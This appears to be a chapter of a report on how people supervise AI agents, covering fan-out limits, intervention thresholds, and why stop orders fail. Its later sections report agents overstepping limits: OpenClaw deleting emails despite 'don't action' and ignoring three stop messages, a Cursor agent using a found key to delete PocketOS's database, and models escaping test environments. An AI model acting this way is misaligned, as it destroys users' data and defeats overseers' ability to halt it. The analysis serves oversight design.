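People who stay with a task may be right to do so. Leaving a half-finished repair has a price, because the overseer has to work out all over again where things stood. Finishing first does no harm to the other problem if

*time to finish the current task ≤ time left for the other problem − time needed to deal with it*

Suppose the engineer at the online shop needs two more minutes to finish restoring some lost orders when the refund agent announces that it will start paying customers in 15 minutes. Checking the agent's list will take five minutes, so the engineer has 10 minutes to spare and should finish the restoration first. If the agent will start in six minutes, the engineer has only one minute to spare and should switch to checking the list now.

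The engineer can also pause the refund agent, finish restoring the orders and then check the list. Pausing takes a few seconds and makes both deadlines much less important, provided it leaves the refunds in a safe state. Refusing to leave a nearly finished task is harder to justify when the interruption can be that short.

The engineer can't apply the rule without knowing how urgent the other problem is. The experiment marked urgent fires with their own symbol, but an agent that has misunderstood its task usually won't mark its mistake as urgent. An overseer who stays with one agent because the others look fine may have made a reasonable choice, even if it turns out badly.

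### How many agents can one person supervise?

The more agents people run, the more often they have to choose which one gets their attention. Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate how many one person can manage from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an agent can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the overseer then needs to get it back on track, including the time to find out what it has been doing. The largest manageable number, which these researchers call the fan-out, is

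*number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose each agent can run for 12 minutes before it needs 3 minutes of attention. While one agent runs, the overseer has time to attend to 12 / 3 = 4 others, so the fan-out is 5.

This schedule leaves the overseer no spare time. Suppose agent A has an unusual fault that takes 20 minutes to diagnose instead of the usual 3. Even an agent the overseer checked just before A would go unattended for 20 minutes, 8 minutes over its limit. In a regular rotation, the other agents would have been waiting longer.

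| Agent | Minutes unattended when the diagnosis starts | Minutes unattended when it ends | Minutes beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 29 | 17 |
| C | 6 | 26 | 14 |
| D | 3 | 23 | 11 |
| E | 0 | 20 | 8 |

The overseer then has to work through the queue at three minutes per agent. By the time the overseer reaches E, it too is 17 minutes late. Pausing the other four agents before starting the diagnosis loses some of their working time but avoids most of the risk.

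An overseer who spends all 20 minutes on A is experiencing lockup only if another agent needs attention more. A's fault may be the most urgent, but the formula can't show which agent needs attention most because it treats them all alike.

In practice, five is probably an upper limit. If switching between agents adds a minute to each visit, the fan-out falls to 12 / 4 + 1 = 4. The formula also treats the agents as independent, but agents that edit the same files can cause problems for each other. Neglect time is also hard to predict. One of the 12 daily agent users Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* said that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

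Neglect time also suits a robot that slowly drifts off course better than many AI agents. An agent that stops to ask a question can usually wait for hours with no harm except delay. No realistic schedule of checks would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, so the fan-out is useful only for planning around slower failures.

### What happens when people run several agents

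Some people already seem to be near their limit. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at their own research organisation. Participants most commonly ran three agents at once. Most had never run more than eight, though one had given small, separate tasks to 20 in the cloud. A participant who ran five or six at a time described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", as the formula predicts for someone with no spare time.

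These users often lost track of one agent while dealing with another. One said they occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in a single session. Participants most consistently missed questions and errors, the signals that needed the fastest response, and some found that an agent had been waiting for an answer for some time. In a separate survey of 16 developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel, 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status and 10 were unsure when to intervene.

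An overseer can also become absorbed in something unrelated to the agents. Eleven of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed turned to other work while an agent ran, and they often spent longer on it than they intended.

These accounts resemble lockup but don't establish it. Someone who misses an alert, as on flight 401, hasn't seen the problem and may not be reluctant to switch tasks. Most of the waiting agents were also probably no more urgent than the person's current task. Two developers linked the delays to lost productivity, which is much less serious than a second fire.

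Long and colleagues also ran an experiment with the 16 developers they had surveyed. Each developer spent 20 minutes on each of two small software projects, one with their usual kind of coding assistant and one with an added tool that planned the work and showed what each agent was doing.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
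| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With the tool, developers supervised about one more agent and felt much better informed. Their rating of how successfully they corrected the agents rose only slightly, and that rise could easily be chance. Noticing that an agent needs help is apparently easier to improve than giving the right help. But the last two rows are the developers' own ratings, and the study did not require anyone to review the code or merge the agents' changes, so agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

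In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had thirty participants solve arithmetic problems while a single agent filled in a spreadsheet in the background. The researchers instructed the agent to put two wrong values in each of three columns, then counted the errors in the finished work. Each wrong entry deducted 12 points and each correct one added 3, so fixing a mistake was worth 15 points, the same as solving 15 arithmetic problems correctly.

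Despite this incentive, the spreadsheets contained 2.51 errors on average when the agent reported only through a chat window. A small display with pictures and colour-coded warnings reduced the average to 1.31, although participants neither switched tasks significantly more often nor spent significantly longer watching the agent. The errors probably remained mostly because participants didn't notice them. If participants had known about the errors and put off fixing them, a better display should have helped less.

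None of these studies tests cognitive lockup itself in people who supervise AI agents. Researchers would need to ensure that overseers saw a second, clearly more urgent problem while working on the first, then measure how long they took to turn to it. They could vary how close the first problem was to being solved and whether overseers could pause the second agent.

If the older findings carry over, overseers should be most at risk when they think they have almost finished with one agent. A coding agent could keep an overseer feeling that way for an hour, because each reply can make the fix look one step away. But pausing a second agent is much quicker than putting out a second fire, so overseers should find it easier to interrupt what they are doing, if they remember that they can.

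## Deciding whether and how to step in

Once overseers are looking at the right agent and have some idea of what is wrong, they still have to decide whether and how to intervene. They can get this wrong in four ways. Suppose the engineer at the online shop sees the agent preparing to delete 4,000 orders.

| Error | What the engineer does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in too late | Reads the log for two minutes, then stops the agent | Most of the orders are already gone |
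| Not stepping in at all | Assumes that the agent has checked the rows | All 4,000 orders are gone |
| Stepping in needlessly | Stops the agent, although the rows are real duplicates | Customers wait an hour longer for the fix |
| Stepping in the wrong way | Tells the agent to keep only each customer's newest order | The agent deletes even more real orders |

An overseer who steps in more readily will be late less often and miss fewer problems, but will also interrupt more good work. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Stepping in more readily doesn't prevent an overseer from choosing the wrong kind of intervention, and may make that mistake more likely.

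### How likely does a problem have to be?

Let *p* be the probability of a real problem, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if there is one, and *C* the cost of a stop if there isn't. On average, stopping saves *pH* and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*, so the overseer should step in when

*pH > (1 − p)C*, which means *p > C / (C + H)*

Suppose a needless stop costs the shop $50 and losing real orders would cost $5,000. The threshold is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%, so the engineer should stop the agent even when 98% sure that the deletion is fine. For a bad file edit that would cost only $100 to fix, the threshold is 50 / 150, or 33%.

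An overseer who follows a 1% threshold will often stop the agent needlessly, which is acceptable because 100 needless stops cost no more than one lost batch of orders. A needless stop is a bad decision only if the overseer had reason to think the risk was below the threshold. A company that criticises staff for every needless stop encourages them to wait for more certainty than its costs justify.

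Overseers can also use the threshold to decide when an alert is worth acting on. In the earlier example, 9 of the monitor's 209 alerts were real, or about 4%. Stopping the agent at every alert would waste $10,000 on false alarms (200 × $50) and prevent $45,000 of harm (9 × $5,000). If there were a tenth as many harmful actions, only 0.4% of alerts would be real, and the same policy would waste about $10,000 to prevent $4,500 of harm.

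*H* includes only the harm a stop can still prevent. If the stop has a 10% chance of taking effect in time, *H* falls to $500 and the threshold rises to about 9%.

People can't estimate small probabilities precisely, but with a threshold this low they rarely need to, since any specific reason for suspicion probably puts the risk above 1%. A more serious difficulty is that the engineer loses an hour's work if the stop is needless, while customers lose their orders if nobody stops the agent. Engineers who consider only their own losses will step in too rarely.

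### When to pause before investigating

The threshold treats the decision as a single choice between stopping the agent and letting it continue. The engineer can also investigate before making a final decision, either with the agent paused or while it runs. Pausing first pays when

*probability of a real problem × harm per minute if there is one > cost per minute of a pause*

The left side is the expected harm per minute. The length of the investigation doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides equally.

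Suppose the engineer sees a 10% chance that the refund agent is paying the wrong customers. Wrong payments would cost $300 a minute, and pausing the agent would cost $5 a minute. The expected harm from letting it run is $30 a minute, so the engineer should pause it. A ten-minute investigation would then cost $50, compared with an average of $300 if the agent kept running. If the chance were only 1%, the expected harm would be $3 a minute, less than the cost of pausing, and the engineer could investigate while the agent worked.

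Some harm happens all at once, like the deletion of the orders. The engineer can express it as a rate by dividing the expected loss by the time in which it might happen. A 10% chance of losing $5,000 at some point in the next 20 minutes is an expected loss of $500, or $25 a minute.

The rule fails when stopping midway is itself dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving the shop's customer records to a new database, and stopping halfway would cost $1,000 to repair. A ten-minute pause would then be worthwhile only if it prevented more expected harm than the $1,000 plus the usual cost of ten minutes' pause. Unless letting the agent continue is very dangerous, the engineer should wait until it reaches a safe state and pause it there. A pause can also do harm by interrupting something useful, such as blocking an attack on the company's network. Pausing achieves little if the harm no longer depends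 on the agent, as in the heart operation where the drug kept flowing after the doctor had switched off the controller.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An order router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order issued by the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

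Knight had written new code for a trading programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When Knight installed the new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, flagged orders switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough shares.

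From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

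The loss averaged about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that rate, even a 10% chance of a serious fault would have justified disconnecting the router, unless doing so cost more than $1 million a minute. Disconnecting it would certainly have been expensive, since Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The staff didn't know how fast they were losing money. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

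### Halting a system and changing it

The failure at Knight came from the one server that had not received the new code. Removing the code was still a reasonable idea. When a system fails just after a change, people often undo the change first, and this often works.

| | If the new code is at fault | If the old code is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trading and investigate | The losses continue | The losses continue |
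| Remove the new code | The losses stop | The fault spreads to seven more servers |
| Disconnect the router | The losses stop growing | The losses stop growing |

Disconnecting the router limits the harm whatever the cause, so the staff could have done it before they had a diagnosis. Removing the code helps only if the diagnosis is right. Suppose the staff had been 80% sure that the new code was to blame, and that orders were spread evenly across the eight servers. Removing the code would have had a 20% chance of multiplying the harm by eight, for an expected harm of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times that of leaving the servers alone. Removal would have been better than doing nothing only if they were more than 87.5% sure. Nobody at Knight could have worked this out at the time, because it depends on knowing how the fault would spread.

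Pausing an AI agent stops it without changing any data. Telling it to "put the rows back" makes a further change, which the agent will carry out with whatever misunderstanding caused the problem. Restoring a backup also changes the data, and can wipe out orders that arrived after the backup. An engineer should therefore pause the agent and copy the current data before trying either fix.

### What Boeing assumed that pilots would do

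Some designs are safe only if a person steps in promptly and correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. If the sensor was wrong, the pilots had to counter the movement and, if it continued, switch off the electric motor that drove the stabiliser. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

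NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing expected with what crews did. Boeing had assumed, in line with the aviation regulator's guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and act immediately. It tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a possible stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

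| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered several movements and switched off the motor. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, and switched off the motor, but it was apparently on again shortly before impact | Crashed |

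All three crews reacted to the movements, but none, including the crew that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and recommended that manufacturers account for every alert that could accompany a fault. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the board's chairman emphasised that the report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

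A developer could easily make a similar mistake when testing how people oversee an AI agent. If testers know that the agent is about to misbehave and have nothing else to do, they will probably press the stop button quickly. A more realistic test would give them ordinary work and a cluttered log, and introduce the fault without warning.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured this kind of response most extensively in partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. The time from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver intervened averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

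| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

Drivers evidently took longer to take over when they had more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how quickly people choose to act, and they may be able to act faster.

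These averages are a poor guide to how much time a design should allow. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some drivers may take much longer than average, and that collisions are most likely in these cases. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Three seconds would probably be too little time for many drivers.

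The meta-analysis also did not measure how well people drove after taking over. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes. Haste may partly explain this, but drivers also took over faster in heavy traffic, which could itself have caused some of the crashes.

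A driver usually only has to brake or steer around something visible, but the engineer at the shop has to read a command and judge which rows it will delete. So a few seconds is probably close to the minimum for an overseer who gets a clear alert and only has to press a stop button. Practice and audible alerts should help overseers as they help drivers, though we can't tell from the driving studies how much.

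### When people step in with web agents

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded in detail when people step in while an AI agent uses websites. Twenty participants each worked on 20 tasks with an agent in their browser, for 400 runs in total. The researchers set half the tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and participants could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any point.

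On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the participant 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. Participants stepped in for three main reasons:

- **To correct errors.** The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or repeated the same useless step.
- **To enforce a preference.** The agent ignored a price limit, or the participant realised only while watching that they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste.
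- **To help or take precautions.** The agent struggled with a complicated page, or the participant took over before it could make a mistake that might be impossible to undo.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether they gave control back.

| Group | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely stepped in |
| Takeover | Stepped in seldom and late, then usually finished the task themselves |
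| Hands-on | Stepped in often and took many steps, sometimes returning control |
| Collaborative | Stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently returned control |

The researchers chose the number of groups and sorted only 20 people, so other studies may not find the same four groups. Like Anthropic's interruption rates, the data leave out problems that participants missed.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict, before each step, whether the participant would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, who never did. The best model was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. A rule that always predicts "no intervention" gets the same score, because people intervened on only 37 of those steps. The model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. The study's headline improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points is relative to the same models before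 training, which did far worse than the simple rule.

Even so, users liked an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison is largely between different people. The ratings covered convenience, control and speed, but not how many errors users prevented, so an agent that seldom interrupts can get high ratings and still fail to ask for help when it matters.

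Better predictions would not completely solve this problem, because even a model that perfectly predicted when people intervene would not flag the things people usually miss. To learn when people should step in, the model would need data on what happened after each decision.

### How recent errors should change the decision

The threshold and the pause rule both treat each decision separately, but an agent's errors may come in clusters. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead to another mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* At each moment, either a person directs the work with AI help or the agent works alone. The person costs more but can check the work, and the researchers assume this makes further errors less likely. Each handover also has a cost.

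Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In logs from coding agents, predictive models that included earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. But the analysis was exploratory, and the error labels were provisional.

They then used simulations to find a good policy for switching control. In runs that began with the agent in control, the person was in control for only 0.9% of the time when the effect of each error on later ones was half its baseline strength. This rose to 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. The person's share of the time also fell from 76.0% to 13.7% when the cost of human work rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline.

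When handovers were more burdensome, the policy kept control with whoever already had it. A person who takes over therefore also has to decide when to hand the work back. Returning control too early risks another cluster of errors, while keeping it too long wastes the person's time.

The simulation can't establish how much time real overseers should spend in control, because its costs and the benefit of checking are assumptions. It also assumes that the overseer learns of every error immediately, which is doubtful given the silent defects in earlier experiments. It excludes emergency stops, so it applies to longer periods of supervision rather than to the few seconds before a deletion. Its most useful lesson for the engineer is that a recent error should raise the estimate of *p* for the next action, which may justify a pause that would not have been worthwhile an hour earlier.

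### Stepping in at the wrong moment

People who step in for good reason can still choose the wrong moment or the wrong remedy. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how much these choices matter, but they tested AI supervisors, not people. The supervised agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and corrected stock records in a simulated online shop.

The test used 87 recorded runs, of which 62 ended in failure and 25 in success. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far, without knowing how it ended, and could replace the action with another. It could do this only once per run. The researchers then tried the replacement five times, each time restoring the shop to that point, carrying out the new action and letting the original agent continue. For comparison, they did the same with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds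 on a second try without help.

| AI supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Stepped in needlessly | Gain in success rate on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

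The supervisors stepped in on almost every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half, so most of the remaining failures came from when and how they stepped in. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and usually made the agent read a document or an order. The agent still had to make the crucial decision later and could repeat its mistake.

GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it saw a whole failed run afterwards and chose one action to correct, 14.5 more than it gained live on the same runs. The other three supervisors tested both ways showed no clear difference, so this may be specific to one model. Still, being able to explain a failure afterwards is evidently not always enough to prevent it.

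Some interventions did harm. In one of the tests on finished runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund. The agent succeeded in three of five attempts with its original action, but in none after the change.

Needless interventions did almost no damage in this setting, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. The researchers still deducted five points for every intervention, needed or not, to account for the disruption. After this deduction, the supervisors' average gains over all 87 runs ranged from 18.1 to 29.1 points. Needless interventions would matter more in ordinary use, where a far smaller share of runs are heading for failure than the 62 of 87 here.

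People might do better than these AI supervisors because a person watching a real agent can pause it, look at the orders and correct it more than once, while the AI supervisors had a single action and could not talk to the agent. But people might also do worse, because few would read the whole run before every irreversible action, as the AI supervisors did.

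## Making a stop take effect in time

Once an overseer decides to stop an agent, they have to send the order through some channel, such as a chat window or a typed command, and either the agent has to obey it or other software has to enforce it. Even then, commands already running may finish, other services may carry out requests they have accepted, and the agent's keys may still work. In the time-budget condition, all of this counts as time to act, which can easily exceed the time spent noticing, explaining and deciding.

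### Four messages to OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw was running on Yue's Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app. Yue had told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started clearing the inbox anyway. Yue posted screenshots of the conversation, and Willison (2026) gives the times and wording they show.

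| Time | What Yue did | What the time went on |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | Asked what was going on and what the agent was doing | Getting an explanation |
| 6:01 | Wrote "Do not do that" | A channel that did not work |
| 6:02 | Wrote "Stop don't do anything" | The same channel |
| 6:03 | Wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" | The same channel |
| After 6:03 | Ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes | Reaching a channel that worked |

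Meanwhile the agent kept running commands, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Asking for an explanation took about a minute. Trying to stop the agent through chat then took about two minutes, plus the time to run to the computer. The screenshots show only whole minutes, so each figure could be off by almost a minute, and they don't show when Yue reached the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only after "I killed all the processes on the host".

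Yue could have saved the first minute by pausing before asking for an explanation. But a pause sent through the same chat would probably have failed too, so the advice to pause first only helps overseers who have a working way to pause.

Yue says the original error happened because the inbox was too large. The software compacted the conversation, condensing older messages to make room, and lost the instruction to wait. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue had grown overconfident because the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks.

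The reason the stop orders failed is less clear. They may have been held in a queue. *Command queue*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, explains that by default a message sent during a run reaches the agent only after its current commands finish. A command that loops until the inbox is empty could then delete everything before the agent reads "stop". However, the page dates from some months later, and the February version may have worked differently.

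Another possibility is that the software didn't recognise the orders as orders. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw" and several similar phrases to those that abort a run, and made the software accept exclamation marks, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of Yue's orders. A plain "stop" also works, but "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so the agent would presumably receive it as an ordinary message. To kill background processes, the user has to ask the agent, which again depends on the agent reading and obeying a message.

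### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how a Cursor agent ran into a login problem in the staging environment on April 24, 2026. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

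If an engineer had been watching the screen and had needed three seconds to notice the request, five to understand it and two to stop the agent, the stop would have come after ten seconds, one second too late. Stopping the agent sooner probably wouldn't have helped either, because Railway already had the request. A very attentive engineer might have seen the agent looking for a key beforehand, but Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this key could delete anything, so the search would hardly have looked dangerous. An approval prompt could have prevented the deletion.

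Better vigilance could have helped Yue, though. The agent cleared the inbox in batches over at least a few minutes, so each minute sooner she stopped it would have spared some emails. Going straight to the computer at 6:00 would have saved about three minutes.

Other incidents fall between these two. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, an overseer who stopped it after 40 seconds would have saved about 60% of them.

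Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent at PocketOS used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. This is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Railway both describe a Railway key, and the command they both published goes to Railway's address.

However, Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab describe that key differently. Crane says PocketOS created it to manage web domains. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, calls it an account-scoped token, which gives access to everything in a customer's account. Both can be true, since a key created for one purpose can have much wider permissions. But they disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a more limited key. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered keys limited to one workspace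 or project, but concedes that it didn't make it obvious which to pick.

### What keeps running after a stop

Stops also fail in the software that developers use to build agents. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that check whether an action still happens after someone has paused, refused or cancelled it. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, but in all five the request held back only that action, while other actions from the same step went ahead.

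For example, the online shop's agent might ask to delete the duplicate orders and, in the same step, email customers that their duplicates are gone. The engineer refuses the deletion, but the emails have already gone out. Even an immediate refusal would not have stopped them, because the framework cannot accept an answer until the emails have been sent. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came later or depended on the approval did.

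Cancelling a run was also unreliable, because every framework could report a run as cancelled while a command already under way still took effect. Whether this happened depended on technical details that an overseer would normally never see, such as how the command was running.

It's hard to say how often this matters in practice. In live tests with AI models, an action slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem with approvals.

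Killing the agent's process is more forceful. *Airlock* (2026), which also compares agent frameworks, reports that this is the only forced stop they offer and that their other ways of halting work in progress mostly rely on cooperation. One framework, CrewAI, has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps.

Work can continue elsewhere after an agent's process is killed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has made a reservation with an outside service and left a job in a queue. The overseer gets confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's key and sees its process exit. A worker on another machine then picks up the job and turns the reservation into a real transaction.

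Zhu and Wang propose that each service the agent has used should refuse further actions under the agent's old authority and account for the actions it accepted earlier. Their system reports that the agent's authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that this can't be determined, and it never treats a lack of response as proof of a stop. In a small test suite without real outside services, an action scheduled before the stop went through when the overseer only cancelled the task, but not when the receiving service had a block in place.

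### Five ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it can leave running | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | Everything, if the agent ignores it. Otherwise, commands under way and background processes | Anyone who can message the agent |
| Killing the process | Jobs on other machines, requests that services have accepted, half-finished changes | Someone with access to the computer it runs on |
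| Revoking its keys | The agent itself, its other keys, requests that services have accepted | The account's owner or an administrator |
| A spending or rate limit | Everything below the limit | Whoever runs the account, in advance |
| Automatic blocking | Anything the blocker doesn't recognise, and earlier actions | Whoever runs the agent, in advance |

Sending an agent a message is the easiest way to try to stop it, but also the least certain to work. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

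In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respond to ordinary messages partway through a task. When the user added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved the new goal in about 55% of 165 web tasks. Some of the tasks may simply have been too hard for it. The study didn't include stop orders, which should be easier to follow than a changed goal.

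The more forceful ways to stop an agent tend to be further from the overseer. Yue could message the agent from a phone but had to reach the Mac mini to kill it. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a smart speaker in Germany blasted music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. The owner couldn't stop it by phone, and it kept playing until the neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. People who supervise an agent by phone need a stop button on the phone, and a program separate from the agent should carry out the stop so that the agent can't ignore it.

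Revoking a key works even if nobody can find the agent, but the overseer has to know which keys the agent holds, and revoking one may break other work that relies on it. At PocketOS, revoking the key during the nine seconds would probably have been too late, but a key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

A limit leaves the agent running but gives the overseer more time to stop it. If an agent can spend at most *L* dollars a minute and someone takes *t* minutes to stop it, the loss can't exceed *L × t*. An agent that pays the wrong customers $300 a minute for ten minutes costs the shop $3,000. With a limit of $20 a minute, the same delay costs at most $200. But a limit on requests would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

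Limits also have to allow for payments whose outcome is unknown. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a purchase that gets no reply. If the software assumes the purchase failed and frees the money, the agent may buy the same thing twice, but holding the money indefinitely may stop useful work. The software should therefore count the purchase against the limit until the seller confirms whether it went through.

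### Blocking an action before it runs

When harm takes only seconds, the stop has to be automatic. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier for its internal test environments that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. It checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can investigate afterwards instead of having to react within the time budget.

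Anthropic also put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. At the end of August 2026, some of those environments were still paused, pending a manual review or an updated version. The classifier targets escapes from a test environment, so it does not replace a check on ordinary work such as deleting orders.

Ending the whole task makes false alarms expensive. Suppose a task takes 200 harmless actions and the blocker wrongly flags 2% of them at random. The chance that it ends the task needlessly is

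*1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%*

With one false alarm in 5,000 actions, the chance falls to about 4%. A blocker could instead refuse only the suspicious action and let the agent continue, which makes false alarms much less disruptive. But the agent can then look for another way to do the same thing.

Khan built a gate outside the agent framework that every action must pass through before it affects anything else. The gate holds actions while an approval is pending and refuses them after a stop. In tests, it prevented all the failures Khan had found in the frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent can't bypass it. The PocketOS agent used a key it had found to contact Railway directly, so a gate would have needed to control all of the agent's network traffic, which Khan's system can do.

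### Safe states and undo

Stopping an agent can leave a set of changes half finished. Databases can avoid this by grouping the changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the engineer kills the shop's agent halfway through deleting 4,000 orders in a single transaction, the database undoes the partial deletion and keeps all the orders. But the transaction doesn't cover emails or refunds, because other companies' systems handle those.

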